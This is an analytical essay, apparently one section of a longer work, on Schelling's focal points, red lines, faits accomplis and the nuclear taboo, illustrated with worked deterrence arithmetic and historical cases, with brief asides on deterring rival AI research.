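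With the line at 60, the step from 59 to 60 does exactly as much damage as the step from 60 to 61. The deterring state ignores the first and responds to the second because of what each side will expect afterwards. Ignoring the step to 60 means accepting 0.5 in damage, while ignoring the step to 61 exposes the state to the remaining forty points, which would do 20 in damage. So the critics are right that the two steps are nearly identical, but this does not make the response irrational.

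Myerson explains the defence of national borders in the same way. A state may react strongly to a tiny violation because it fears that a weaker reaction would lead the world to expect it to give up much more territory without a fight.

Suppose the rival gains 12 by crossing unopposed and loses 30 if the deterring state responds. If it puts the chance of a response at *p*, crossing is worth 12 × (1 − *p*) − 30*p* on average. This is negative when *p* exceeds 12/42, or about 29 per cent, so the rival may hold back even if it thinks the deterring state would probably not respond.

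Any line below 80 gives the deterring state a reason to respond, and nothing in the arithmetic makes 60 more natural than 45 or 70. The two sides will prefer different lines, however, since a line at 20 leaves the deterring state with a loss of 10 and a line at 70 with a loss of 35. They are in much the same position as the players who won money only if they matched on heads or tails but wanted different matches.

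A line at 90 fails to deter even if everyone recognises it, because too little is left to protect beyond it. Recognition makes a threat credible only where the side making it would lose more by letting the line be crossed than by responding.

The same payoffs also support a second stable outcome, in which nobody expects the deterring state to respond at 60 or anywhere else. If it did respond at 60, the rival would treat the response as a one-off and soon resume. The deterring state would have given up 10 to delay a few steps worth 0.5 each, so it does better to tolerate them, which confirms what the rival expected.

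### How far tolerance is taken as permission

The example assumes that both sides would read a tolerated crossing as permission for everything beyond it. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence (2017)* supports a version of this assumption with a formal model in which a defender worries about a challenger's future intentions. Under some conditions, even a very minor transgression tests whether the challenger will be belligerent later. The defender can then credibly threaten war over it, even though the transgression matters little and the challenger is probably not belligerent.

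Other models lead to a different result. Treisman (2004) points out that fighting may improve a state's reputation for resolve but also uses up the resources it needs for later challenges. Even a resolute state may therefore leave a challenge unanswered, and observers who understand why will not see it as weakness.

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) studies a small probing attack that may lead to a larger one. Some challengers want only the first prize, so the defender can wait to learn whether this one wants more. If the defender is committed strongly enough to punishing the larger attack, tolerating the small one is a sign of strength, and only a defender whose strength is in doubt needs to prove it by punishing early.

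Levine and Ohanian's example of a challenger with limited aims is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response, and launched no larger attack on the Greek part of the island or on Greece in the next 49 years. They place Hitler and Putin among the challengers who went on to further attacks. These classifications are made in hindsight, however, and a government facing the first attack does not yet know which kind of challenger it has met.

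The worked example can include this doubt. Suppose the deterring state thinks there is a chance *r* that a rival who crosses 60 unopposed will go on to 100, and that otherwise the rival will stop one point past the line. The expected loss from tolerating the crossing is then 20*r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*), which exceeds the loss of 10 from responding when *r* is above about 49 per cent. With the line at 40, that threshold falls to about 32 per cent. If a response might fail to halt the rival, responding at 60 is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. With an earlier line, a response is worthwhile at lower values of both probabilities.

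Schelling himself warned against resting a threat on a single critical point. When harm builds up step by step, he thought it may be more credible to threaten a small punishment for each step. For example, he would threaten a man who wants to kick a dog with modest punishment for each step the man takes towards it. Carrying out the first few small threats also makes the later ones more believable. The early, mild sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would be a response of this kind.

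In the worked example, this method works only if the deterring state has a response that lowers its own payoff by less than 0.5. If its only response lowers its payoff by 10, the rival can avoid a response by advancing in small steps, so the deterring state needs a line at which a large response makes sense.

### Five tests for a usable line

Schelling's argument and the arithmetic together suggest what a line needs if it is to deter:

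1. It differs in kind from the points on either side of it.
2. No other line nearby has an equal claim to attention.
3. Both sides can see when someone crosses it.
4. Enough is still at stake beyond it to make a response worthwhile.
5. The side that must stop there can bear to stop.

A difference in kind need not be physical. The ground just north of the 38th parallel is like the ground just south of it, but the parallel was already "on everybody's map", as Schelling put it, and by 1950 it divided two governments. Both sides must notice the distinction and know that the other notices it. A bare number such as 60 is less likely to meet this condition. A rival that reaches 61 can say that everybody meant roughly 60, and a large response to one extra point will look absurd to anyone who did not already see 60 as the line.

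Competing lines cause trouble even when each is clear. In October 1950 China had named the 38th parallel as the limit for American troops, while the main boundary the Americans observed was the Yalu. A third candidate was the narrow waist of the Korean peninsula between them. Schelling thought an army could have advanced to the waist without signalling that it meant to go farther. Each place was easy to recognise, but neither government could tell from that which one the other would fight over.

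Myerson finds a similar problem in the ancient Greek historian Thucydides. Athens had a reputation for ruling the Aegean islands, which people could understand as a claim to every island or only to those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The people of Melos, who were Dorians, hoped that Athens would accept the narrower version. Either version could have lasted if everybody had accepted it. The Athenians feared that if they spared Melos, other islands would adopt the broader version and revolt, so they destroyed Melos.

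The Yalu also shows why it matters that both sides can see a crossing as well as the line itself. The river was the most conspicuous boundary in the war, yet tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers crossed it without Washington or the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, knowing.

The deterring state's conduct must also be visible. Myerson argues that its adversaries must be able to judge whether it has done what it promised, because otherwise it will be tempted to deny that the threat ever applied. Schelling argued that a response confined to the place of the provocation makes its limits fairly clear, while a response somewhere else leaves the other side guessing how far it will go.

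In the worked example, a line at 60 differs from a line at 90 in the stakes that remain beyond it. Those stakes depend on what both sides think the remaining distance is worth, so a line can lose its deterrent effect if the deterring state comes to think the rival has already taken most of what matters.

Stopping must also be tolerable, or a state will take very high risks to avoid it. Schelling wrote that a deterred enemy needs "some tolerable recourse", or it will fight like a trapped lion. It also needs reason to believe that the deterring state will leave it alone if it complies. In the worked example, a rival that gained 12 by crossing stopped at a 29 per cent chance of a response. If stopping would leave it so exposed that crossing was worth 60, it would stop only if it thought the chance was above 67 per cent. China faced something like this at the Yalu. Staying behind the river meant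 accepting an American army on its border, and its foreign ministry had called MacArthur's operations a serious menace to the country's security.

### Whether the expectation rests on anything

A sceptic may object that the argument is circular. The deterring state responds because tolerance would encourage the rival, tolerance would encourage the rival because both sides think the line matters, and both sides think the line matters because the deterring state would respond. Schelling conceded that without further support his account would be "vague and somewhat mystical". He supported it with games in which people who could not communicate still converged on the river or on an equal split, which showed that such shared expectations exist. The later experiments make this answer weaker for rivals than for partners.

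Myerson gives a better answer by showing that ordinary property rights have the same circular structure. Suppose two people stand near an object worth 99. Each can claim it or give way, and if both claim it, a fight costs each of them 1. If everyone expects the first person to claim it, the second does best to give way, since getting nothing is better than losing 1. The same holds with the roles reversed. If neither has a recognised right, each may instead claim the object 99 per cent of the time, and they then fight so often that each gains nothing on average.

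An object is the same whoever owns it, and only people's expectations about who owns it determine the owner. People still rely on ownership every day, and someone who ignores it faces real consequences. The circularity therefore does no harm if each person's best choice, given what the others will do, is to keep to the arrangement.

Expectations can also supply the punishment for breaking an arrangement. Myerson imagines two people who meet twice. At the first meeting each gets 30 if both are friendly, but one who is aggressive toward a friendly partner gets 50. The second meeting is the islanders' game, in which two friendly people each get 30 more than two aggressive people do. If both expect that aggression at the first meeting will make them enemies at the second, the aggressor gains 20 at once and loses 30 later. The rules and prizes of the second meeting are the same whatever happens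 at the first, but the change in what each person expects of the other is enough to keep both friendly.

Some lines would fail even if people believed in them. The line at 90 in the worked example is one, because a deterring state that believed in it would still do better to tolerate a crossing. Schelling thought that nearly all thresholds in limited war are matters of belief and expectation, but he saw limits to this. Some people held that any organised fighting between American and Soviet soldiers would amount to a general war that could end only with the exhaustion or collapse of one side or both. Schelling found it hard to see how even a strong belief in this could have made it true.

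The circularity does make a line fragile. On 13 December 1950, as Chinese armies drove south, Zhou Enlai told his envoys at the United Nations how to answer proposals for an armistice in *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Wu Xiuquan and Qiao Guanhua* (Zhou, 1950). He wrote that the Americans had long since violated the 38th parallel and that it "is no longer in existence". Zhou had a motive for saying so, because his own troops were about to cross the parallel in the other direction, but he could make the claim only because the Americans had crossed first.

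The 38th parallel nonetheless regained some of its standing, and Schelling later counted it as a powerful focal point for the stalemate that followed. It was still on every map, and no better-known line had replaced it. However, the armistice of 1953 set the line at the existing front, which crossed the parallel at an angle, rather than at the parallel itself.

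## How rivals test a line and get round it

When North Korea's army invaded across the 38th parallel in June 1950, the violation was unmistakable. Many challengers instead quickly seize something small, so that the other side must either accept the loss or start a war over it. Strategists call this a fait accompli.

### Taking ground without starting a war

Most theorists have described international crises as contests of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Altman instead describes one side looking for something it can take on its own and the other setting red lines to prevent it. The challenger doesn't have to seem more willing to fight, because it can win by finding a move that the red line does not cover. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international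 security, draws the same contrast in its introduction to his later article *Advancing Without Attacking*.

Altman collected data on every such land grab since 1918 and found that states gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening a neighbour until it gave the land up. His study, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), counts 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, as The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then occupied large areas, whereas challengers now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

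Altman examines two cases in detail, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. West Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviet Union on air corridors to the city, but nothing comparable for roads and railways. In June 1948 the Soviets closed the land routes without attacking anyone. The Western powers could have sent an armed convoy, which might have had to shoot first. Instead they supplied the city by air, which left the Soviets to decide whether to shoot down unarmed planes. The Soviets did not shoot, and they lifted the blockade the following May.

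The United States drew its line in Cuba before the crisis, when President Kennedy warned in September 1962 that he would not accept offensive weapons on the island. The Soviet government replied that the arms it was sending were defensive, while secretly shipping nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the missiles hardly changed the military balance. On the day Kennedy saw photographs of them, he told his advisers that he should perhaps have said a month earlier that the United States did not care. But because he had said he would not accept them, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger.

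Kennedy's reasoning supports Schelling's account of why a line matters. He thought the missiles were worth a confrontation largely because of what the Soviets would expect next if he let them stay. But the case shows that a public line can fail to prevent a crossing and then commit the state that drew it to a very dangerous response.

### Whether arbitrary lines are the weak ones

Altman argues that red lines fail because of weaknesses that are essentially types of grey area. In territorial disputes, these are islands that lie awkwardly between two countries' main territories and stretches of border whose position is unclear. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other.

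The meaning of that share depends on how common grey areas are. If they made up a fifth of the places that states could have tried to seize, they attracted land grabs at eight times the rate of other places. If they made up two-thirds, they attracted them at the same rate. The places that nobody tried to seize are also hard to interpret. Henry Kissinger, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, observed that deterrence "can only be tested negatively, by events that do not take place". A border may be quiet because the line deters a neighbour or because the neighbour has no interest in crossing it.

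Even if the effect is large, Altman's territorial data are evidence only against lines whose position or coverage is unclear. The data include no separate test of sharp lines drawn in arbitrary places.

A sharp line could still be weaker for being arbitrary if both sides doubt that anyone will fight for the first kilometre beyond it, as critics of a red line for AI research expect. Schelling thought instead that an arbitrary trigger could make a threat firmer, but his argument works only if both sides already treat the line as special. Borders offer a way to test this, since some artificial lines are familiar and others are new.

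### Old lines and new ones

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders that secession, partition and the use of force produced in the twentieth century. They found that states mostly reused administrative frontiers, such as the edge of a former province or colony, rather than putting borders where nationalities divided or where armies could best defend them.

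Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier gives negotiators the kind of stopping point Schelling described in the short run, and lets everyone coordinate on the same limit in the long run. Tax collectors, courts and land registries on each side already use it, so officials and residents don't have to learn a new one.

Borders that followed earlier administrative frontiers had fewer territorial disputes later, and a much lower risk of military confrontation when disputes arose. This is good evidence for Schelling's idea of focal points, because an old provincial boundary is usually no more natural than a new line a few kilometres away, but people on both sides already recognise it. The 38th parallel, by contrast, cut across existing Korean provinces when it became the dividing line in 1945, and it failed within five years.

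One weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned these borders at random. Countries that part peacefully may find it easier to keep the old boundaries, while a line drawn after a war may run wherever the armies stopped, so some of the difference in later disputes could come from the original quarrel. Old lines also sometimes fail. In 1954 the Soviet government moved Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one, which mattered little inside a single state. The boundary became an international border in 1991, and Russia seized the peninsula in 2014.

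### How a line wears away

A fait accompli can succeed in one move. An article in War on the Rocks cites Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956 without first making threats or moving gradually. The same article describes repeated probes of the US-South Korea alliance, which the challenger keeps small enough to avoid retaliation. Such probes can wear down a line that would have survived an open attack.

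China's occupation of Mischief Reef, in the South China Sea, shows the stages. The Philippines claims exclusive economic rights in the surrounding waters, and in early 1995 it discovered that China had built a few huts on stilts on the reef. The crossing was small, and China excused it by describing the huts as shelters for fishermen. The Philippines protested but did not remove them, and its ally the United States took no position on who owned the reef. A few years later China replaced the huts with larger buildings, and the Philippines protested again. By then both governments expected a Chinese presence on the reef, and the dispute was about the size of that presence. China later turned the reef into an artificial island with a runway.

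Maass (2025) defines aggression in the "gray zone" short of war by its unconventional means, ambiguous ways and limited ends, and the huts had all three features. The excuse matters because accepting it lets a government tell itself and others that the line still stands, whereas if the government let an open violation pass, its rival might conclude that it had given up the line. But after several such excuses, the rival may be far past the line without anyone having decided to abandon it.

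The example in the previous section, where the deterring state lost 0.5 for each point the rival advanced and 10 if it responded, shows why waiting does harm. The table gives how likely the rival must be to go on to 100, instead of stopping after one more point, for a response to harm the deterring state less than waiting.

| Level the rival has reached | Further loss if it goes on to 100 | Chance above which responding is cheaper |
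|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 49% |
| 70 | 15 | 66% |
| 75 | 12.5 | 79% |
| 80 | 10 | Never cheaper |

As the rival advances, the state needs to be more certain of the rival's intentions before it acts, because there is less left to protect. Repeated crossings also make the state more certain, so the outcome depends on whether its certainty rises faster than the certainty it needs. Suppose the state initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival means to go all the way. Suppose also that such a rival crosses at every opportunity, while a harmless one crosses half the time, by accident or for an innocent reason. After one crossing the state should raise its estimate to 46 per cent, and after two to 63 per cent.

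If the rival moves one point at a time, the state will tolerate the step to 61 and respond at 62, where it needs only 51 per cent. If the rival moves ten points at a time, it reaches 70 while the estimate is still 46 per cent, and 80 before the state has enough evidence to act. Very small steps are therefore a poor tactic against a government that keeps count of them. The most dangerous steps are the largest ones a rival can plausibly excuse. In AI research, a laboratory might hand a whole stage of its work to AI systems and call it a temporary trial.

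A clearer line leaves rivals fewer excuses, but they may still be tempted to test it. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, observed that a clear red line constrains the state that draws it, because the enemy can use it to test that state's willingness to act. The American line on Syrian chemical weapons in 2012 and 2013 produced such a test. Guzansky thought that a vague line could also deter significantly, while leaving the defender free to choose when and how to respond. But when a rival advances in small steps, that freedom gives the defender another reason to wait.

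Challengers can also exploit the choice of line, because each line leaves a different way round it. Altman and Miller noted that scholars had written almost nothing about the trade-offs between possible red lines for a nuclear weapons programme, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A line at testing is easy to observe, but a state can build bombs without testing them. A line at building a weapon comes closer to the danger, though the work can be hidden. A line at enrichment gives the earliest warning, but a state can say it needs enriched uranium for power stations.

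### Putting a line back

A limited response can restore a line if both sides understand it as a return to the old limit. On 22 October 1962 the United States announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which stopped further shipments without attacking the missiles already there. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The response was strong enough to get the Soviet missiles removed, and the Soviets had reason to think that the United States would go no further.

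The Falklands War is a rougher example. Argentina seized the islands from Britain in April 1982, and its forces tried to avoid killing British soldiers when they landed. Britain sent a fleet, retook the islands by mid-June and did not invade the Argentine mainland. The war killed more than 900 people, many more than the initial seizure had.

By the end of September 1950, the Americans in Korea had driven the North Koreans back almost to the 38th parallel. Stopping there would have shown that an invasion gained nothing and that the parallel still held as a limit. When they crossed it, China could no longer see the campaign as a defence of that line.

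A defender usually loses more by undoing a crossing than by halting it, but undoing it can still be worthwhile. In the worked example, the defender loses 10 by halting the rival at 70, and the 5 of damage that the rival did after passing 60 remains. Driving the rival back to 60 would therefore be worthwhile even if the defender lost 15 by doing so, before counting any benefit from discouraging the next attempt.

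Defenders can also make a small crossing harder to carry out without violence. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman recommended concentrating on deterring and reversing faits accomplis instead of trying to defend every point. He thought a clear declaration was "no panacea" and tripwires were often the best tool. A tripwire is a small force placed where the challenger would have to attack it to advance. The Western garrison in Berlin could not have held the city, but the Soviets would have had to kill American, British and French soldiers to take it.

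The slides also caution that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation or even a fait accompli, that allied troops may not be enough to deter, and that American troops may not be worth the risk. A government would also find it hard to place the equivalent inside a rival's data centre unless the rival agreed to admit inspectors, whom it could then expel without hurting anyone. But their expulsion would be obvious, unlike a gradual increase in automation.

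### When the other side misreads the response

A limited response can restore a line only if the other side understands the response. Schelling's critics say he expected too much of the other side's understanding, and their main example is Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965. The United States gradually intensified the bombing, hoping that North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South and negotiate before the bombing got worse.

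Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, on Vietnam War strategy. Military Strategy Magazine presumes that Schelling's ideas shaped McNaughton's expectations of the bombing, but says it is unclear how far Schelling was involved. Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, has vigorously challenged the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of that involvement. Schelling stopped advising the government in 1970 in protest at the extension of the war into Cambodia.

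Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Schelling*, a blog post that otherwise admires Schelling's work, criticizes his assumption that both sides would read the message in an attack in much the same way. If American aircraft destroyed a quarter of Hanoi, its leaders were supposed to see that they could save the rest by giving way. But a government contains people with different interests, and bombing can strengthen those who least want to compromise. The other side may also take a message differently from how it was meant. At the end of 1965 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for 37 days to show that it was willing to talk, and North Vietnam denounced the peace effort as a deception.

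Schelling later said of the Viet Cong, the communist force in the South, that the Americans had wanted to show that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". Blaming irrationality may be too easy a defence of the theory. Military Strategy Magazine points out that one side may be ready to make any sacrifice for what it wants, however unlikely it is to succeed. Such a side can understand a threat perfectly and still refuse. The failure of the bombing therefore doesn't prove that North Vietnam misread it, and the magazine says the reason for the failure remains unclear.

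The bombing also had a more difficult aim than a red line. It was meant to make North Vietnam stop something it was already doing, which Schelling called compellence, whereas a red line is meant to keep a rival from going further. Some later scholars have questioned whether compellence is always more difficult, but it does require the target to work out how much it must do before the punishment stops.

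A state that tries to restore a line after a rival has crossed it also faces this harder task, because it is asking the rival to go back. So does a state that relies on mild sabotage to signal that a rival's AI research has gone too far. The rival may mistake the sabotage for an accident or for the start of a larger attack, and officials who already wanted to speed up the research may use it to win the argument for doing so.

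Some limits in Vietnam were much clearer. The United States sent more than half a million troops to the South but never invaded the North, partly because its leaders feared that China would intervene as it had in Korea. China sent the North anti-aircraft units and engineers but no army to fight in the South. Each government could see where the other's ground troops were, so neither had to judge how much force the other meant to use.

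## The rule against using nuclear weapons

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, although states built about 125,000 warheads in the seventy years after 1945. More than 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, and the United States lost it without using any of its thousands of warheads, even though North Vietnam had none. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating.

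Schelling thought nuclear weapons had gone unused partly because governments had come to share a convention that these weapons are different. This is his strongest example of a line that holds because people recognise it, since small nuclear weapons and large ordinary ones overlap in power.

### Why zero held where a size limit could not

The smallest American nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, entered service in 1961. Soldiers fired it from a tripod or a jeep.

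| Weapon | Approximate power, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Grand Slam, the largest British bomb of the Second World War | 6.5 |
| Davy Crockett (nuclear), lower yield | 10 |
| MOAB, an American conventional bomb of 2003 | 11 |
| Davy Crockett (nuclear), higher yield | 20 |
| Hiroshima bomb (nuclear) | 15,000 |

A mass air raid could do far more damage than a small nuclear weapon such as the Davy Crockett. American bombers dropped nearly 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo in one night in March 1945 and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Some military planners therefore argued that a small nuclear shell was just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling answered that they had analysed only what the weapons do, and not how enemies find a limit that both will keep. He argued that a distinction can provide such a limit even if it is only "psychic, perceptual,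 legalistic, or symbolic".

Schelling compared it with nationality, the distinction Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning had relied on. He thought one company of American infantry in a foreign war would count as a greater act of participation than billions of dollars' worth of American fuel and ammunition.

Under the rule "no nuclears," two enemies don't have to agree on which nuclear weapons or targets to allow. If they wanted to permit small nuclear weapons and forbid large ones, they could set the limit at one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), five or twenty, and nothing about any of these figures would lead either side to expect the other to choose it. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked whether anyone would expect armies to observe a weight limit on ordinary bombs, at one ton or ten or fifty. If the rule allowed nuclear strikes on troops in the field, the two sides would still have to agree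 how close to a village the troops could be.

Schelling proposed a game in which each player writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, as detailed as they like, and the players win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may choose no limit at all or a complete ban. He predicted that anyone who specified a particular size, rate of fire or type of target would match few other players or none. He offered the game as a thought experiment and didn't claim that it proved which limits would be stable in a war.

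A size limit would also be hard to police. The American B61-12 bomb reportedly has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, so an enemy who saw one falling could not tell whether its yield would be within the limit. After the explosion, the two sides would have to estimate the yield during a battle, and each would have reasons to prefer a different figure. With a limit of zero, they would only have to establish that the explosion was nuclear, which the radiation would reveal.

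Governments can make an arbitrary numerical limit work if they have time to negotiate. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a figure with no basis in physics. Both said they would respect the limit, and testing continued under it for years. But the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, largely because seismologists could not measure the yields precisely. The treaty did not enter into force until the two governments agreed on better verification in 1990. Enemies already at war would have no such opportunity to agree on how to measure violations.

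### How the line gained force

The United States had several reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. It had a limited stockpile, which it wanted to keep for a possible war in Europe, and its allies were alarmed. In December 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use the bomb. Schelling did not recall American officials or the public giving much thought to preserving a tradition of non-use, which hardly existed yet.

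The precedent of not using nuclear weapons in Korea still mattered. In the passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling argued that if the United States had wanted to be free to use them in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, because that would have led everyone to expect their use. The Korean War, the most destructive since 1945, ended without them, and governments began to regard them as weapons of last resort.

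John Foster Dulles, who became Secretary of State in 1953, wanted to stop this. In February he told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that the country must somehow "remove the taboo". A few weeks later President Eisenhower approved a policy document stating that nuclear weapons were as available for use as other munitions. In March 1955, during the crisis over Quemoy, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet.

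Schelling read these statements as attempts to change an expectation, and he thought they failed because "saying so cannot make it so". Dulles could not repeal the rule as a government repeals a written one, because it existed in the minds of people in other countries. Only using the weapons might have changed the expectation. In 1954 American officials discussed using small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Indochina. McGeorge Bundy, whose history of nuclear decisions Schelling draws on, suggests that Dulles's aim was partly to make such bombs internationally acceptable. Schelling thought that a Chinese invasion fleet off Quemoy would have given Dulles a superb opportunity, because he could have used the weapons at sea, in defence and far from civilians, but China never sent one.

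By 1964 the American position had reversed. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give NATO commanders more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Johnson said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", that no nation had used one against another for nineteen years, and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling wrote that "the nineteen years are themselves part of the reason why" the decision would be so serious. The weapons hadn't changed much since Dulles complained about the taboo, but Johnson treated the years of restraint as a valuable precedent that a single explosion would destroy.

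The Soviet government denied throughout the 1960s that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. But it spent heavily on conventional forces there, including aircraft to carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless if any such war was bound to become nuclear. NATO was building up its conventional forces at the same time. Schelling regarded this as unacknowledged arms control, because both sides were paying for the ability to keep a war non-nuclear.

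Later wars gave several nuclear states reasons to break the rule.

| War | Nuclear state | How it ended for that state | Nuclear powers backing the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Stalemate | Soviet Union |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | Withdrawal, then defeat of its ally | Soviet Union, China |
| Sino-Vietnamese War, 1979 | China | Withdrawal after about a month | Soviet Union |
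| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Withdrawal | United States, among others |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | United States | Withdrawal, then defeat of its ally | None openly |

Schelling found the Soviet case most striking. He could not recall any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan. Few people in the 1950s would have predicted that Soviet leaders would behave as if the weapons did not exist.

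### Fear, military need, morality or reputation

Nuclear states may have held back for reasons that have little to do with a shared convention. The simplest reason is fear of retaliation, which probably explains most of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. It explains less in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. An ally might still have retaliated, as the table suggests, but no country was likely to launch a nuclear strike on behalf of the Taliban.

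Nuclear weapons may also have been of little use. Guerrillas seldom gather in large enough numbers to make a good target. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage in Vietnam, and that using them might lead the Soviet Union or China to supply some to the guerrillas. General Colin Powell had his staff examine nuclear options against Iraqi troops before the 1991 Gulf War. He later wrote that damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. But this explanation fits some cases badly, because the targets were better. These included the massed Chinese armies in Korea and the Egyptian bridgeheads on the Suez Canal in 1973, which Israel could probably have attacked with the few nuclear weapons it is thought to have had.

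The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders were also restrained by a growing belief that using nuclear weapons was wrong. At first they mostly worried about public and allied opinion, but later many came to share the belief. In a conversation recorded in April 1972, President Nixon said he would rather use the nuclear bomb on North Vietnam than bomb its dikes. His adviser Henry Kissinger, who was not opposed to using force, answered that this would be too much, evidently without needing to explain why.

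Survivors of the bombings did much to spread the belief. The Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) honoured Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese movement of atomic bomb survivors. It estimated that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed 120,000 people at first and a comparable number in the following months and years. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought that Hiroshima was becoming something like a religious event, and he welcomed this.

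T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for something that governments have repeatedly considered doing and that most nuclear states still plan for. He describes a tradition based on reputation and interest. A state that used the bomb against a weaker enemy would lose standing abroad and set a precedent that others might follow, and these consequences are serious because the weapon is so destructive. American officials had such consequences in mind early on. In a Cold War policy paper quoted by Schwartz (2024), they predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt its justice, and that this doubt would be more common in Western Europe.

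Tannenwald and Paul disagree mainly about why leaders keep the rule. Schelling's account is compatible with both explanations, because a convention requires only that each side expects the others to keep it and to react if someone breaks it. The motive matters when a leader would gain a great deal by breaking the rule, because leaders' judgments of their interests can change faster during a war than their moral convictions.

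### What the surveys found

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the nuclear taboo on the American public. Respondents read about a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill equal numbers of civilians. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Most of those who opposed the nuclear strike feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

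Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or shock Iran into surrender by attacking the city of Mashhad. In July 2015, the polling company YouGov recruited the sample, which was 620 people according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 per cent preferred a conventional attack that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 55.6 per cent did when the attack was nuclear and killed the same number.

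The difference of about 11 points is an uncertain estimate of the effect of the word "nuclear" when the death toll stayed the same. If the 620 respondents were divided evenly among the three versions of the attack, the margin of error would be about nine points either way.

In the third version, a nuclear attack killed two million civilians. According to the Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 per cent approved of the attack that killed 100,000 and almost 60 per cent approved of the one that killed two million. He told Stanford News (2017) that support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

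Support for a nuclear strike fell when people had other choices. When Sagan and Valentino added a deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role without political power, 41.1 per cent took the deal and 40.3 per cent chose the nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Researchers who repeated the original experiment wrote in Iran Daily that support fell dramatically when they changed the format of the question even slightly, especially when they prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the same scenario. The results showed no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war, since answers depended on context, ways of thinking and personal quirks.

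The surveys also leave out much of what a president would face. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that foreign policy elites would probably speak out against a nuclear strike as soon as anyone seriously proposed it, but the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no advice. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize such scenarios for lacking real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, in *International Organization*, calls the evidence impressive but finds the survey literature theoretically problematic.

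If the surveys are roughly right, the American public might not object if a president wanted to use nuclear weapons to save American soldiers. That is evidence against a deep moral taboo, at least among ordinary Americans. It is less of a problem for Schelling's view, because people can follow a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, simply because of what they expect others to do. The opponents in the 2013 study, who worried about what other states would do next, reasoned this way. But such people might change their minds if someone persuaded them that nothing would follow from one small strike.

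### Threats, doctrines and tests since 2022

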